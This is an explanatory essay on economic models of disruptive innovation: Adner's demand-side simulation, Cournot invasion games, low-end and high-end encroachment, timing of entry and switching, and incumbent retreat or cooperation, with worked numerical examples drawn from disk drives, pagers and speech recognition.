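The simulation also leaves out switching costs, network effects and foresight, all of which matter in real markets. Switching costs, such as the expense of redesigning a computer around a new drive, would increase the discount that an invader needs. Seagate's mounting frames were a cheap way to reduce these costs. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, would protect an established product at first but could speed up its decline once enough customers had left. Because the simulated firms have no foresight, an incumbent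 cannot anticipate an invader, and a newcomer cannot accept losses now to gain a bigger market later.

Adner made these simplifications to isolate the effect of demand. If one technology displaces another in a model with no network effects and no clever strategy, neither is necessary for displacement. Behavioural researchers who study firms also commonly assume short-sighted search, in which managers mostly look for improvements close to what they already do. Here the assumption lets the model show an invasion that no firm intends. Firm B takes the most profitable next step, and at some point that step brings in firm A's customers.

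This defence works well for the claim that demand can cause disruption. It helps less in judging how often disruption will happen, because the omitted forces could easily outweigh a difference of a few percentage points in the discount each firm needs.

### Do other simulations give the same outcomes?

*A generative decision analytics framework for modelling disruptive innovation diffusion* (Zeng, Shi and Kyriakou, 2026) simulates a later two-attribute model hundreds of times at each setting. Consumers hear about technologies from mass media or from contacts in a random network. They buy the best technology they know of and can afford, and buy again every five periods. An established technology starts with 0.6 on the familiar attribute and 0.3 on the new one. Ten periods later, a rival enters with 0.3 on the familiar attribute.

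When the rival also has 0.3 on the new attribute, it gains a few customers who had not yet heard of the older product and then loses them. With 0.5 it ends up with nearly 40 percent of the market, and with 0.7 it gets about 55 percent. The two technologies then coexist.

This coexistence follows almost directly from the set-up. Zeng and colleagues assume that consumers judge a technology by the weighted sum of its attributes, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 43 percent of consumers who put a weight of more than 0.57 on the familiar attribute will always prefer the older technology to the strongest of the three rivals. When the weights are clustered towards the new attribute, the rival's share rises to about 70 percent. In Adner's model, a whole segment can switch together because its members share the same weights, whereas a continuous range of tastes will usually leave some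 consumers at the far end who stay with the older technology.

Complete displacement does occur when Zeng and colleagues let sales fund further improvement of the familiar attribute. In one set of runs, the older technology could have become twice as good as its rival on that attribute. In some of these runs it never did, because the rival took its customers early and left it without the sales to fund that improvement. In other runs with identical settings, both technologies survived, because the outcome depended on chance events such as who heard about which product first.

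The rival eliminated the older technology in about 17 percent of some 120,000 runs, which covered a range of starting points and rates of progress. That figure is an average over the settings the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how often displacement happens in real markets. Displacement was most likely when the rival had a large advantage on the new attribute and improved quickly. Runs with identical settings had different outcomes, which is a reason for caution about Adner's results, since he reports a single representative run for each pair of weights.

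The model of Zeng and colleagues cannot test Adner's explanation of why a satisfied customer switches, because price only determines whether a consumer can afford a technology. Among the technologies she can afford, she picks the one with the highest score, even if another costs half as much and is nearly as good. Adding the attributes together also removes the asymmetry, as the earlier calculation showed. The model instead offers a different route to displacement, in which early sales pay for later progress.

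One of their experiments brings back a kind of asymmetry. They give each consumer a minimum requirement for the new attribute, reasoning that a large drive can go into a mainframe but not into a laptop. As the requirement becomes stricter, the older technology loses many of its customers. The rival gains customers at first, mostly people the older technology can no longer serve, and then loses customers too as its own product falls short. The requirement gives the rival a protected home market, but to win the rest of the market, the rival has to improve on the attribute that mainstream customers already care about, as firm B does in Adner's simulation.

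Mount (2012), in *The Mechanisms that Drive Disruptive Innovation*, modeled four segments instead of two: mainframes, minicomputers, desktops and portables. He simulated the model with data on worldwide disk drive shipments and found that the distance between the segments' preferences directly affected how likely disruption was and how fast it happened. This supports the role Adner gives to overlap. Mount also found that the old and new drives could coexist under some conditions, so an invading firm does not always take the whole segment.

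## What changes when firms set prices strategically?

A price cut that attracts mainstream customers also lowers what an invader earns from customers in its original niche. In Adner's simulation, the price cut helped the invader because it won customers in two segments. But if the niche pays well, the invader may earn more by staying there.

Suppose a firm has 100 niche customers, who each pay $10 for a product that costs $4 to make. Its profit is $600. Mainstream customers would switch to the product at $6. If the firm has to charge everyone the same price, it must charge $6 to serve both groups and earns $2 per customer, so the price cut raises profit only if there are more than 200 mainstream buyers. With 150 mainstream buyers, the firm stays in its niche even though its product is good enough for the mainstream and would sell there at a profit.

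As the product improves, the invader needs fewer mainstream buyers. If they would pay $7, 100 of them are enough.

### One price or two

A firm that could charge the niche $10 and the mainstream $6 would keep its $600 profit and earn another $2 from each mainstream customer. It would enter the mainstream market as soon as customers there would pay more than $4, however few there were. Suppose there are 200, and improvements raise what they would pay by $0.50 a year, starting from $3. A firm that can charge two prices would enter after two years, rather than the six it would take with a single price.

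*Price discrimination* means charging different groups different prices. It requires the firm to tell the groups apart and to stop the group that pays less from reselling to the other. A firm that cannot do this might sell two versions of its product and let customers choose, but the cheaper version takes sales from the more expensive one. *Entering New Markets in the Presence of Competition* examines this problem in a model of two firms entering an empty market. Suppose the niche customers in the example value a plain version at $8. If the firm sells it to the mainstream for $6, each niche customer would gain $2 by buying it, so the firm can charge no more than $8 for the full version. It then needs 100 mainstream buyers for the invasion to be profitable, compared with 200 when it sells a single version.

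So far we have treated the $6 as fixed. In practice it depends on the incumbent's price, which the incumbent can change when a rival appears.

### When does isolation break down?

Adner and Zemsky replaced the simulation's step-by-step search with a game between firms using an established technology and firms using a new one. Their customers fall into separate segments, and the two technologies differ vertically and horizontally. The firms compete as in Cournot's model, where each chooses how much to produce and prices settle at the level where all the output sells. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no firm could earn more by changing its own output while the others keep theirs.

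A small example with these ingredients shows how isolation can break down. Its numbers and formulas are illustrative and do not come from Adner and Zemsky's paper.

Every product costs $4 to make. The niche has 200 potential buyers who have no use for the established product. The most they would pay for the new one ranges from $4 to $16, spread evenly. A single newcomer serves them. Its best price is $10, at which 100 people buy and it earns $600, as before. The mainstream has 1,000 potential buyers, and the most they would pay for the established product also ranges from $4 to $16, again spread evenly. Two established firms serve them, and competition brings the price down to $8. Each mainstream customer would pay a fixed amount less for the new product than for the established one. If this gap is $2, the newcomer makes its first mainstream sale at $6.

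The newcomer charges one price and takes the established firms' output as given. If it serves only the niche, its best profit is

*s*(*a* − *c*)² / 4

where *a* is the highest willingness to pay in the niche, *c* is the unit cost, and *s* is the number of niche buyers it gains for each $1 off the price. If it serves both segments, its best profit is

[*s*(*a* − *c*) + *S*(*w* − *c*)]² / 4(*s* + *S*)

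where *w* is the price at which it makes its first mainstream sale and *S* is the number of mainstream buyers it gains for each further $1 off. Isolation breaks down when the second profit is larger than the first, which happens when

*w* > *c* + (*a* − *c*) / (1 + √(1 + *r*))

where *r* is *S*/*s*, the size of the mainstream relative to the niche. Here *r* is 5, so *w* has to exceed $7.48. The established product sells for $8, so the newcomer invades once the gap is below $0.52. If it could charge each segment its own price, it would invade once the gap was below $4.

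At a *w* of $6, the mainstream would have to be more than 24 times the size of the niche, compared with twice the size in the opening example. That example assumed that every mainstream customer would switch at $6. In the Cournot version, the established firms keep selling their planned output at whatever price they can get, so only the first customer switches at $6 and the newcomer has to cut its price further for each additional sale.

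When the gap is between $0.52 and about $0.78, isolation and invasion are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on the established firms' expectations as well as on costs and preferences. If they expect the newcomer to stay in its niche, they produce enough to make entry unattractive. If they expect it to enter, they produce less, which makes entry worthwhile.

### What makes an invasion more likely?

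Adner and Zemsky show that the threat of disruption depends on the rate of technological advance, the number of firms using each technology, the sizes of the market segments, marginal costs (the cost of making one more unit), and whether firms can charge different customers different prices.

Progress in the new technology brings the invasion closer by narrowing the gap. Progress in the established technology delays it, but the established firms offset part of the delay by raising their price. If the established product becomes worth $3 more to every mainstream customer, the gap widens by $3, but the established firms also raise their price by $1. The price at which the newcomer makes its first mainstream sale therefore falls by only $2. This fits the simulation, in which the invasion also depended on how far each product had advanced.

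The number of firms has opposite effects on the two sides. The table shows the gap below which isolation breaks down when each firm charges one price. If that gap is negative, isolation breaks down only when mainstream customers value the new product more than the established one.

| | One established firm | Two established firms | Three established firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newcomer | $2.52 | $0.52 | −$0.48 |
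| Two newcomers | $3.68 | $1.68 | $0.68 |
| Three newcomers | $4.26 | $2.26 | $1.26 |

A larger number of established firms lowers the mainstream price, so a newcomer has less to gain there. When there are more newcomers, the niche price is lower, and each of them gives up less by cutting its price further. An incumbent is therefore most at risk when it has a monopoly in the mainstream market and the niche is crowded. Adner's simulation could not show this because it has only one firm on each side.

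Segment sizes also qualify the simulation's results, because preference overlap and preference symmetry describe what customers want but not how many customers there are. With the other numbers unchanged, a newcomer whose niche is as large as the mainstream will not invade until *w* reaches $8.97, while $6.15 is enough if the mainstream is 20 times the size of the niche. A large, profitable niche can protect the incumbent because the newcomer has more to lose by leaving it.

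If the newcomer's unit cost falls from $4 to $3, it can invade at a gap of $1.23 instead of $0.52. The $1 saving widens the permissible gap by only $0.71 because it also makes the niche more profitable. A newcomer that can price discriminate does not face this trade-off, so the saving widens its permissible gap by the full $1.

### What happens to prices, profits and welfare?

According to Adner and Zemsky, a shift from isolation to disruption lowers prices and raises social welfare, but may raise or lower the profits of the firms using the new technology. Social welfare is firms' profits plus customers' gains, where a customer's gain is her willingness to pay minus the price. The table shows the shift's effects in the example when there are two established firms, one newcomer and a gap of $0.50.

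| | Isolation | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the new product | $10.00 | $6.65 |
| Price of the established product | $8.00 | $7.15 |
| Newcomer's share of mainstream sales | 0% | 15% |
| Newcomer's profit | $600 | $700 |
| Profit of each established firm | $1,333 | $990 |
| Social welfare | $6,233 | $6,675 |

The niche customers get the largest price cut, even though neither their needs nor their supplier's costs have changed. They paid $10 because their supplier had no reason to set a price that would attract anyone else. Once it also sells to the mainstream, they pay the same price as everyone else.

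The newcomer takes only 15 percent of the mainstream, so disruption has begun but is not complete. An established firm in a Cournot market keeps selling as long as the price is above its cost. With one newcomer, the established firms in the example leave the mainstream only when its customers value the new product about $10 more than the old one, but with ten newcomers that threshold falls to about $1.20. Complete displacement therefore seems much more likely when several firms adopt the new technology than when only one has it.

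Competition among newcomers also explains how an invasion can reduce their profits. Suppose there are two newcomers and the gap is $1.60. In isolation each earns $267. Either could earn $278 by expanding into the mainstream if all the other firms kept their output unchanged, so isolation cannot last. But once both have entered and the established firms have responded, each newcomer earns only $223, less than if neither had invaded. Sun and Lin (2021), in *Adoption Time of a Maturing Disruptive Technology in a Duopoly Market*, find a related effect in a model of two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. In their model, increased competition between technologies typically cancels the extra profit the new one would have brought.

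The welfare gain may depend on the newcomer charging every segment the same price. Suppose instead that it can charge each segment separately and enters the mainstream when the gap is $2. Mainstream customers benefit from a lower price, but social welfare falls by about 1.5 percent because some of the newcomer's sales displace a product that costs the same to make and that customers value $2 more. Niche customers gain nothing, since they still pay $10. In this example, price discrimination makes the invasion happen earlier, when the new product is still a poor substitute.

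Adner and Zemsky also examine how disruption affects the incentive to innovate. In the example, disruption changes which improvements are worth making. While the newcomer stays in its niche, it earns nothing extra from a small improvement that only mainstream customers value. After the invasion at a gap of $0.50, an improvement worth $0.10 to each mainstream customer raises the newcomer's profit by about $37. An improvement worth $0.10 to each niche customer raises it by about $2, down from $10 before the invasion. The newcomer's original customers are now a small part of its business, and it may lose interest in what they particularly want.

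The established firms also gain more from improving their product after the invasion. An improvement worth $0.10 to their customers earns each firm about $31, compared with $22 before, because it now also wins back sales from the newcomer. This supports the simulation's finding that an invaded firm turns towards performance. The reason is different, though, because in the simulation the firm's less demanding customers had left, while here its customers want the same things as before and only the competition has changed.

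### Can a merger cause disruption?

In the standard Cournot analysis, a merger that does not reduce costs lowers welfare, and it raises the merging firms' profits only if the market is already highly concentrated. Adner and Zemsky show that neither result necessarily holds if the merger changes which technologies compete with each other.

Suppose the example has three established firms, one newcomer and a gap of $0.50. The mainstream price is $7, and the newcomer stays in its niche. Two of the established firms then merge. If the newcomer stayed in its niche, the mainstream price would rise to $8 and the merged firm would earn $1,333, less than the $1,500 the two firms earned together before. But a price of $8 is high enough to draw the newcomer into the mainstream market. After it enters, the mainstream price is $7.15, and the niche price falls from $10 to $6.65. Social welfare rises by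 about 2 percent, while the merged firm's profit drops to $990. Mainstream customers are slightly worse off than before the merger, so the welfare gain depends on including the niche.

A merger between newcomers can have the opposite effect. With two established firms, two newcomers and a gap of $1.60, all four firms compete in the mainstream, and the newcomers earn $446 between them. If they merge and continue to serve both segments, they earn only $348. But the merged firm can earn $600 by retreating to the niche, where it has a monopoly. The merger is profitable because of this retreat, and the price of the new product rises from about $5.50 to $10.

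A competition authority that looked only at the mainstream might misjudge both cases. Reisinger and Zenger, in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition*, show that the price effect of a Cournot merger depends only on the number of firms and the market share of the smaller merging firm. To use this result, the authority has to know which firms are in the market. In the first merger, three firms sell to the mainstream both before and after the merger, but the third firm afterwards is a different one, with a different technology. Zemsky and Adner, in *Strategy Dynamics through a Demand-Based Lens*, treat market boundaries as evolving as technologies improve.

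### Customers on a line

Another family of models arranges all customers along a line instead of dividing them into separate segments. Its central term is *encroachment*, the spread of a new product into an existing market. *High-end Encroachment Patterns of New Products* (Van der Rhee, Schmidt and Van Orden, 2012) distinguishes low-end encroachment, in which the new product enters at the low end of the market and spreads upwards, from high-end encroachment, in which it sells first to high-end customers and then spreads downwards.

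The direction depends on how customers' willingness to pay (their *reservation price*) varies along the line. Suppose there are 100 customers, numbered in order of what they would pay for the old product. Customer *x* would pay 2*x* dollars, so customer 30 would pay $60. The old product costs $40 to make. With no rival, its maker charges $120 and sells to customers 60 to 100.

A new product now appears, and customer *x* would pay 40 + *x* dollars for it. Customer 30 would pay $70, more than for the old product, but customer 90 would pay $130, less than for the old one. On a graph, the line for the new product starts higher and rises less steeply. Each customer compares the two products by subtracting price from willingness to pay. With each successive customer, willingness to pay rises by $1 more for the old product than for the new one, so whatever the prices, the buyers of the new product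 have lower numbers than the buyers of the old one.

The table shows what happens as the new product becomes cheaper to make. The prices are Nash equilibria, meaning each firm sets its best price given the other's. They are calculated for this example, which does not reproduce any one published model.

| Unit cost of the new product | Price of the new product | Price of the old product | Buyers of the new product | Buyers of the old product | Old product's profit |
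|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet on sale | – | $120 | – | 60 to 100 | $3,200 |
| $70 | $77 | $89 | 37 to 51 | 51 to 100 | $2,359 |
| $40 | $60 | $80 | 20 to 60 | 60 to 100 | $1,600 |
| $20 | $49 | $74 | 9 to 66 | 66 to 100 | $1,176 |

When the new product costs $70 to make, the incumbent loses no customers. It sells more units than before because it has cut its price, and everyone who buys the new product had previously bought nothing. But the incumbent's profit has fallen by a quarter, which it would miss if it tracked only sales volume. It starts to lose its former customers only when the new product's unit cost drops below $40.

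*Case Article—Seagate–Quantum*, a teaching case about these two drive makers, describes the same pattern, in which the new technology seems to pose little threat at first because it sells to low-end or new customers. The case presents low-end encroachment as the way to recognise a potentially disruptive technology. Its example is a smaller disk drive, which it contrasts with Intel's Pentium IV, a processor that sold first to high-end customers.

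High-end encroachment occurs in the example only if the new product's line is steeper than the old one's. Suppose customer *x* would pay 3*x* − 60 dollars for the new product. Customer 90 would then pay $210, compared with $180 for the old product, while customer 30 would pay $30, compared with $60. If the new product costs $100 to make, it wins only the customers above 92. If its cost falls to $60, it wins everyone above 76. The direction of the spread depends on the slopes of the two lines, and its extent depends on their heights and the products' costs.

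*The Impact of an Integrated Marketing and Manufacturing Innovation* (Schmidt and Porteus, 2000) uses a single-period model in which one number, the "degree of product/process innovation", lets a manager determine an innovation's effect on sales, prices, market segments and profits. An example suggests how one number could cover both product and process innovation. If every customer would pay $10 more for the new product, its maker gains exactly as many customers, and as much profit, as if the product cost $10 less to make.

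Other versions add time and a separate starting market. *Changes in product attributes and costs as drivers of new product diffusion and substitution* (Schmidt and Druehl, 2005) attributes a product's spread to better attributes and falling costs, whereas diffusion theory had typically emphasised communication, such as word of mouth. *A strategy for opening a new market* (Druehl and Schmidt, 2008) models a new product that first opens a "detached" market, where it meets a very different need from the old product, and only later encroaches on the old product's low end. The 3.5-inch drive fits this version best, since its first buyers wanted portable computers.

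Managers rarely know the slopes of these lines. Schmidt and van der Rhee (2014) offer them a simpler guide, which sorts new products into six positions by whether their basic functionality is better or worse than competitors' and by how groundbreaking their novel attributes are.

### Where the two kinds of model disagree

The models differ on whether an invader needs a niche. In Adner and Zemsky's account, the disruptive technology begins in a niche that values it for its own reasons. Low-end encroachment needs only a flatter line. Suppose every customer in the last example valued the new product $40 less, so almost nobody would choose it at equal prices. If it cost $30 to make, it would still win customers 37 to 51 on price alone. An analyst who looked only for products with an enthusiastic niche would miss this kind of invader.

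They also predict different price paths. With separate segments and a single price, the newcomer holds its price at $10 while its product improves for the mainstream, then cuts the price by a third when isolation breaks down. On the line, its price falls gradually with its costs, and it gains customers a few at a time. A sudden price cut in the niche, with no matching fall in costs, would therefore be evidence of separate segments. If the newcomer can price discriminate, however, it has no reason to make that cut, and the niche price is little help in identifying the right model.

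Finally, the line implies that under low-end encroachment, the incumbent first loses the customers who would pay least for the old product. This agrees with Adner's simulation, where the customers with the lowest functional thresholds switched first. The segment example predicts no order, because it assumes every mainstream customer sees the same gap between the products. The difference comes from that simplifying assumption, not from strategic pricing. If demanding customers saw a larger gap than undemanding ones, a newcomer in the segment model would also win the undemanding ones first.

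## When does the invasion come, and what can the incumbent do?

In Adner and Zemsky's game, isolation breaks down as soon as the entrant's product is good enough, so the date of the invasion depends on how fast the technologies improve. Real firms can also influence the date. An entrant can hold back a product that is ready to sell, and an incumbent can replace its old technology with the new one. *Disruptive Timing* (Chu, Li and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2025) models both decisions as a game. The entrant chooses when to enter with the new technology, and the incumbent then decides whether and when to switch to it. Unlike the firms in Adner's simulation, both firms look ahead, and the entrant can work out how the incumbent will respond.

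### What each firm takes into account

In this model, a product can improve in two ways. General progress, such as better components, helps every firm that uses the technology. Firm-specific learning helps only the firm that does it, and starts when that firm adopts the technology. An incumbent that switches therefore gives up what it has learned about the old technology and starts learning the new one later than the entrant did. If learning adds 2 points a year to each firm's product and the incumbent switches three years after the entrant arrives, the entrant keeps a permanent 6-point lead.

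The entrant also pays a fixed cost to enter the market, and the incumbent pays one to switch, for example by retooling its factories.

Customers choose between the two products by performance and by a personal taste for one firm or the other, which the model treats as random. If a firm's product leads by *L* points, its market share is

1 / (1 + e^(−*L*/β))

where β measures how much tastes vary. When β is 10, a 10-point lead brings in 73 percent of customers. When β is 5, the same lead brings in 88 percent. A firm's yearly profit is proportional to β × ln(1 + e^(*L*/β)), so even a firm with the worse product earns something.

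### Why a moderately slow challenger can be more dangerous than a fast one

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the article. Suppose β is 10, the profit formula gives millions of dollars, and both firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. The new technology starts 2 points behind the old one. Each firm gains 2 points a year by learning the technology it uses. Entering the market costs $20 million, and switching technologies costs $10 million.

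If the incumbent switches as soon as the entrant arrives, the two products are equally good and each firm gets half the market. The incumbent's half is worth $69 million, or $59 million after the cost of switching. The cases in the table differ only in how much faster the new technology gains from general progress than the old one.

| New technology's yearly gain on the old one from general progress | Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's eventual market share |
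|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Enters at once | Switches at once | 50% |
| 1 point | Enters after 3.7 years | Never switches | 100% |
| −1 point | Enters at once | Never switches | 0% |

The incumbent survives the fastest challenger but not the moderately slow one. If the slower challenger entered at once, the incumbent would switch, because keeping the old technology would be worth only $45 million. But while the challenger waits, the incumbent gains 2 points a year from learning and the new technology gains 1 from general progress. After 3.7 years the incumbent is 5.7 points ahead, and keeping the old technology is worth as much as switching. The challenger then needs nearly six years to catch up, and the incumbent discounts whatever it loses after that. By waiting, the challenger loses several years of sales but eventually takes the whole market.

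The fast challenger gains 3 points a year from general progress, while the incumbent gains only 2 from learning, so the old technology becomes harder to defend each year.

Chu and colleagues call a challenger slow if its yearly gain from general progress is no larger than the incumbent's yearly learning, and fast if it is larger. They conclude that complete displacement is more likely with moderate progress than with fast progress. They also find that the challenger has to wait longer when customers' tastes vary more, because sales then shift more slowly between the firms.

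The danger here is to the firm's survival, which may matter less to its owners than its profits do. In the example, the incumbent's future profits are worth about $59 million on the day the challenger arrives, whether the challenger is fast or moderately slow. The slow challenger also leaves the incumbent with a monopoly for 3.7 years before arriving, so the owners should prefer it even though it eventually destroys the firm.

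The model also holds the incumbent's rate of learning constant, although a threat may speed it up. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, a study of the whole carburettor industry over twenty years, reports an unexpected burst of innovation from firms whose technology was under threat. Such a "last gasp" can give incumbents false hope or fend off the new technology. In the timing model, faster learning would make keeping the old technology more valuable to the incumbent, so an entrant would not need to wait as long to deter it from switching.

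### Five types of disruption

Chu and colleagues sort the outcomes by when the entrant comes and how the incumbent responds. They use "disruption" more broadly than usual, to include cases where the old technology disappears but the incumbent survives by adopting the new one.

| Type | Entrant | Incumbent | Conditions | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Enters at once | Never switches | Switching is expensive and entry is cheap | Digital cameras and Polaroid |
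| Postponed | Waits | Never switches | Slow challenger: switching is affordable, but delay makes it unattractive. Fast challenger: switching is expensive and entry moderately so | Cloudflare and Akamai |
| Passing | Enters at once | Switches later | Fast but immature challenger; entry and switching are both fairly cheap | ChatGPT and Google Search |
| Phased | Waits | Switches later still | Fast but immature challenger; entry is more expensive | Samsung's folding phones and Apple |
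| Partial | Enters at once | Switches at once | Switching is cheap | Robinhood and Charles Schwab |

An incumbent that never switches loses the whole market only if the entrant's product improves faster than the incumbent's, counting both general progress and learning. If the entrant's product improves more slowly, the entrant wins some customers at first and then loses them all, as in the last row of the earlier table. Chu and colleagues call this "pretend" disruption and leave it out of the five.

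When the challenger technology improves quickly, an entrant can deter the incumbent from switching to it by entering early. Each year adds to a lead that the incumbent can never make up, so by the time the old technology has fallen behind, switching may no longer be worth the cost. Samsung launched its first folding phone in 2019 at $1,980, with a hinge that let in dust. It sold fewer than half of the million phones it had promised. By 2025 Samsung was on its seventh generation, and Apple had not launched a folding phone. Samsung's head start may be part of the reason, but nobody can observe what Apple would have done without it.

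The postponed type is also hard to identify. Akamai, founded in 1998, delivers web content through a global network of specialised hardware. Cloudflare entered with software running on ordinary hardware more than ten years after that approach became well known. By then, Akamai had invested so much in its network that switching was hard to justify. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Cloudflare waited for this reason, so they cannot determine whether the disruption was postponed or perfect.

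They give small disk drives as an example of perfect disruption. But Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives a year after Conner did, and it survived. For Seagate at least, that episode looks more like passing disruption.

### Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and it gained more than 100 million users in two months. Many people saw it as a threat to Google's search engine, which had dominated the market for two decades and earned its money from advertising. Google had invented the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in 2017, but did not move its search engine fully to the new technology. The common explanation is that Google was slow to see the danger.

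Chu and colleagues suggest that Google may have had good reason to wait. They estimate that an immediate switch to generative AI would have cost it tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit. They considered the technology commercially immature as of 2025, because it was expensive to run, carried legal risks and did not earn enough to cover its costs. Google could let ChatGPT take some of the market and switch once better chips had made the technology cheaper, which would be a case of passing disruption.

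They do not claim that their model is the only explanation, or that Google will succeed. Passing and perfect disruption look the same while they are happening, since in both the entrant grows and the incumbent holds back. They think it may take years or decades to find out which one this was.

The case also differs from the basic model in ways that probably favour Google. In the model, an incumbent that switches starts learning the new technology from nothing, whereas Google had worked on transformers for years before ChatGPT appeared. Google can also offer a chatbot alongside its search engine. Chu and colleagues report that their main conclusions about timing still hold in versions of the model where the incumbent has an advantage when it switches, or can sell both technologies at once.

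Other models also give incumbents a reason to delay. Penconek and Pagliarani (2025), in *Disruptive innovation*, find that a late response can be the most profitable, depending on how quickly customers adopt the innovation. In Sun and Lin's model, a market leader that adopts early to keep an entrant out may lose ground to its established rival, which is still profiting from the old technology.

### Retreating to customers who prefer the old technology

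In the timing model, customers may prefer a particular firm, but none is attached to a technology. An incumbent that keeps an inferior technology therefore has no group of customers to retreat to. The retreats that Adner and Snow describe depend on customers who still prefer the old technology when the new one is widely available.

One of their examples is the one-way pager. In *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, a report from a conference where they presented the work, Klein (2009) wrote that pagers were still popular in hospitals. A pager's low-powered signal works better around medical equipment than a phone's and interferes less with the equipment. Before mobile phones, hospitals and other customers bought the same pagers, so it was hard to tell from sales figures that hospitals had a special reason to want them. This became clear when the other customers switched to phones.

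Suppose a pager service costs $5 a month per customer to provide. Of its 1,000 customers, 900 would pay up to $15 a month and the other 100, all hospitals, would pay up to $40. The firm charges $15 and earns $10,000 a month. Once phones arrive, the 900 will pay at most $6, but the hospitals will still pay up to $40. If the firm cuts its price to $6 to keep everyone, it earns $1,000. If it raises the price to $40 and serves only the hospitals, it earns $3,500. Keeping only the hospitals shrinks the firm but is the better choice, provided that $3,500 covers the fixed cost of running the network.

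This differs from the move upmarket in Adner's simulation, where the remaining customers needed more performance, which the invader could eventually supply. Hospitals keep the pager for a different reason, which a better phone screen or longer battery life doesn't change. In economic terms, a retreat lasts only if customers differ horizontally, because vertical differences only delay the invasion. Even a horizontal difference can disappear if the new technology improves on the attribute the remaining customers care about, such as interference.

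The new position may be in a different market from the old one, and it may take time to produce gains. The Strategic Management Society's *Sticking with old technology can be a strategic move* describes a study by Xu Li of the traditional Chinese medicine industry in the 1990s. Firms that kept the old technology while competitors adopted a new one could decline at first and then recover, sometimes surpassing their earlier performance.

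### Waiting, then cooperating

An incumbent can also let the entrant prove the technology and then license it or buy the company. The economist Joshua Gans argues on his blog Digitopoly that most technologies that start out worse stay worse. An incumbent that tried each of them would disappoint its existing customers. An entrant has no such customers to lose, so it risks less by testing the technology.

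Marx, Gans and Hsu (2014), in *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, put this argument into a model with two periods. After a successful test, the two firms gain from a deal if

(1 − *a*)*v* + (1 − *b*)*V* > *C*

Here *v* is the profit the technology would add to the incumbent's business, and *a* is the fraction of it that the entrant could capture by competing. *V* is the incumbent's profit from its old product, and *b* is the fraction it would keep under competition. *C* is the incumbent's cost of integrating the technology. If *v* is 50, *a* is 0.4, *V* is 100 and *b* is 0.6, the left side is 70. The firms remain rivals if *C* is 120. If the technology improves enough to lower *C* to 60, they do better by cooperating.

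Marx and colleagues tested whether firms behave this way by tracking 579 speech recognition companies from 1952 to 2010. They used some 15,000 pages of trade journals to record whether each firm competed by selling to end users or cooperated by licensing its technology. They also counted a sale of the company as cooperation if the terms were good.

They classed three speech recognition technologies as potentially disruptive: recognition without special hardware, recognition of only a few key words, and recognition that does not limit speakers to a list of allowed phrases. Early adopters were the 118 firms that took up one of these within three years of its introduction. Their systems were worse at first, with an average vocabulary of about 6,800 words compared with 15,700 for other firms. Their sales per employee also started lower but eventually overtook those of the other firms.

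| Strategy | Early adopters (118) | Other firms (461) |
|---|---|---|
| Competed throughout | 58.5% | 49.2% |
| Cooperated throughout | 21.2% | 36.0% |
| Competed, then cooperated | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| Cooperated, then competed | 4.2% | 5.2% |

The difference in the third row is statistically significant but is based on only 15 early adopters. It arises partly because early adopters were more likely to start out competing. Among firms that started out competing, 18 percent of early adopters later cooperated, compared with 14 percent of the others.

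The result is stronger in a year-by-year analysis, where a competing firm was about four times as likely to turn to cooperation in the year it adopted one of the three technologies. The timing is slightly awkward for the theory, which would place the change after a market test, but the result also held when Marx and colleagues let the effect fade over later years. It also held when they stopped counting acquisitions as cooperation. They caution that the association may not be causal.

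One of the firms, Vlingo, first sold a speech app directly to smartphone users and later licensed the technology to phone makers. Its co-founder Michael Phillips recalled that the app helped win those deals by proving the technology worked and that consumers liked it.

Most early adopters in the speech technology industry never cooperated with incumbents, even though the industry suited cooperation fairly well. Patents protected the technology, so a firm could negotiate without much fear that its partner would copy it. Disk drives, by contrast, were easy to copy, and entrants could hire other companies to make them. Marx and colleagues suggest that these conditions, along with the incumbents' reluctance, explain why disk drive entrants competed to the end.

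For cooperation, the entrant needs a first group of customers who will buy its product while it is still worse, since otherwise there is no market test. The incumbent's own customers must then come to want the improved version. Neither condition requires customers who will always prefer one technology. If the two groups' preferences overlap so little that the outcome would be isolation anyway, *b* is close to 1 and the incumbent would gain little by removing a rival.

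## Does the evidence bear the demand-side models out?

Price and sales records could contradict three implications of the demand-side models. The first is that customers value each added unit of performance less than the last. The second is that an invader charges a lower unit price than the incumbent while its product is still worse. The third is that the invader comes from a segment whose progress serves the mainstream, as progress in laptop drives served desktop makers.

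Scholars have mostly discussed individual cases of disruption and have rarely tested any version of the theory quantitatively. The few quantitative tests they have published do not confirm it, according to *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

### What drive prices can show

Adner's own evidence is a series of unit prices for 1984 to 1990 from Disk/Trend, the trade report that also supplied Christensen's figures. The 3.5-inch drive had the lower unit price but cost more per megabyte. If it had also cost more per unit, Adner could not have explained why desktop makers with no interest in its smaller size bought it.

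But average prices can mislead, because they mix drives of different capacities. Suppose half of all 5.25-inch drives hold 20 MB and sell for $300, and the other half hold 80 MB and sell for $900, so the average price is $600. If every 3.5-inch drive holds 20 MB and sells for $350, the 3.5-inch drive is $250 cheaper on average, but a customer who needs 20 MB pays $50 more for it. A fair test would compare the cheapest 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives that met a given buyer's needs.

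Even a like-for-like series would not show why customers switched. A desktop maker that took the cheaper drive may have had all the capacity it needed, as in Adner's explanation. It may equally have valued capacity at a constant, low rate all along, as customers do in Mussa and Rosen's model, and switched when the discount became large enough. Distinguishing the two would require tracking the discount over time. If customers began to switch for smaller discounts while the gap in megabytes stayed the same, that would favour Adner's explanation, though they might still have switched because they expected suppliers to abandon the larger format.

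### The notebook counterexample

In the same 2002 paper, Adner discussed a displacement that had not happened. Notebook computers had become good enough for most desktop users, but desktops still outsold them. He attributed this to the notebook's unit price, which was still too high.

Notebooks overtook desktops in worldwide shipments in the third quarter of 2008. The price gap between them had narrowed by then, which fits Adner's view that price was holding notebooks back, but notebooks still cost more on average.

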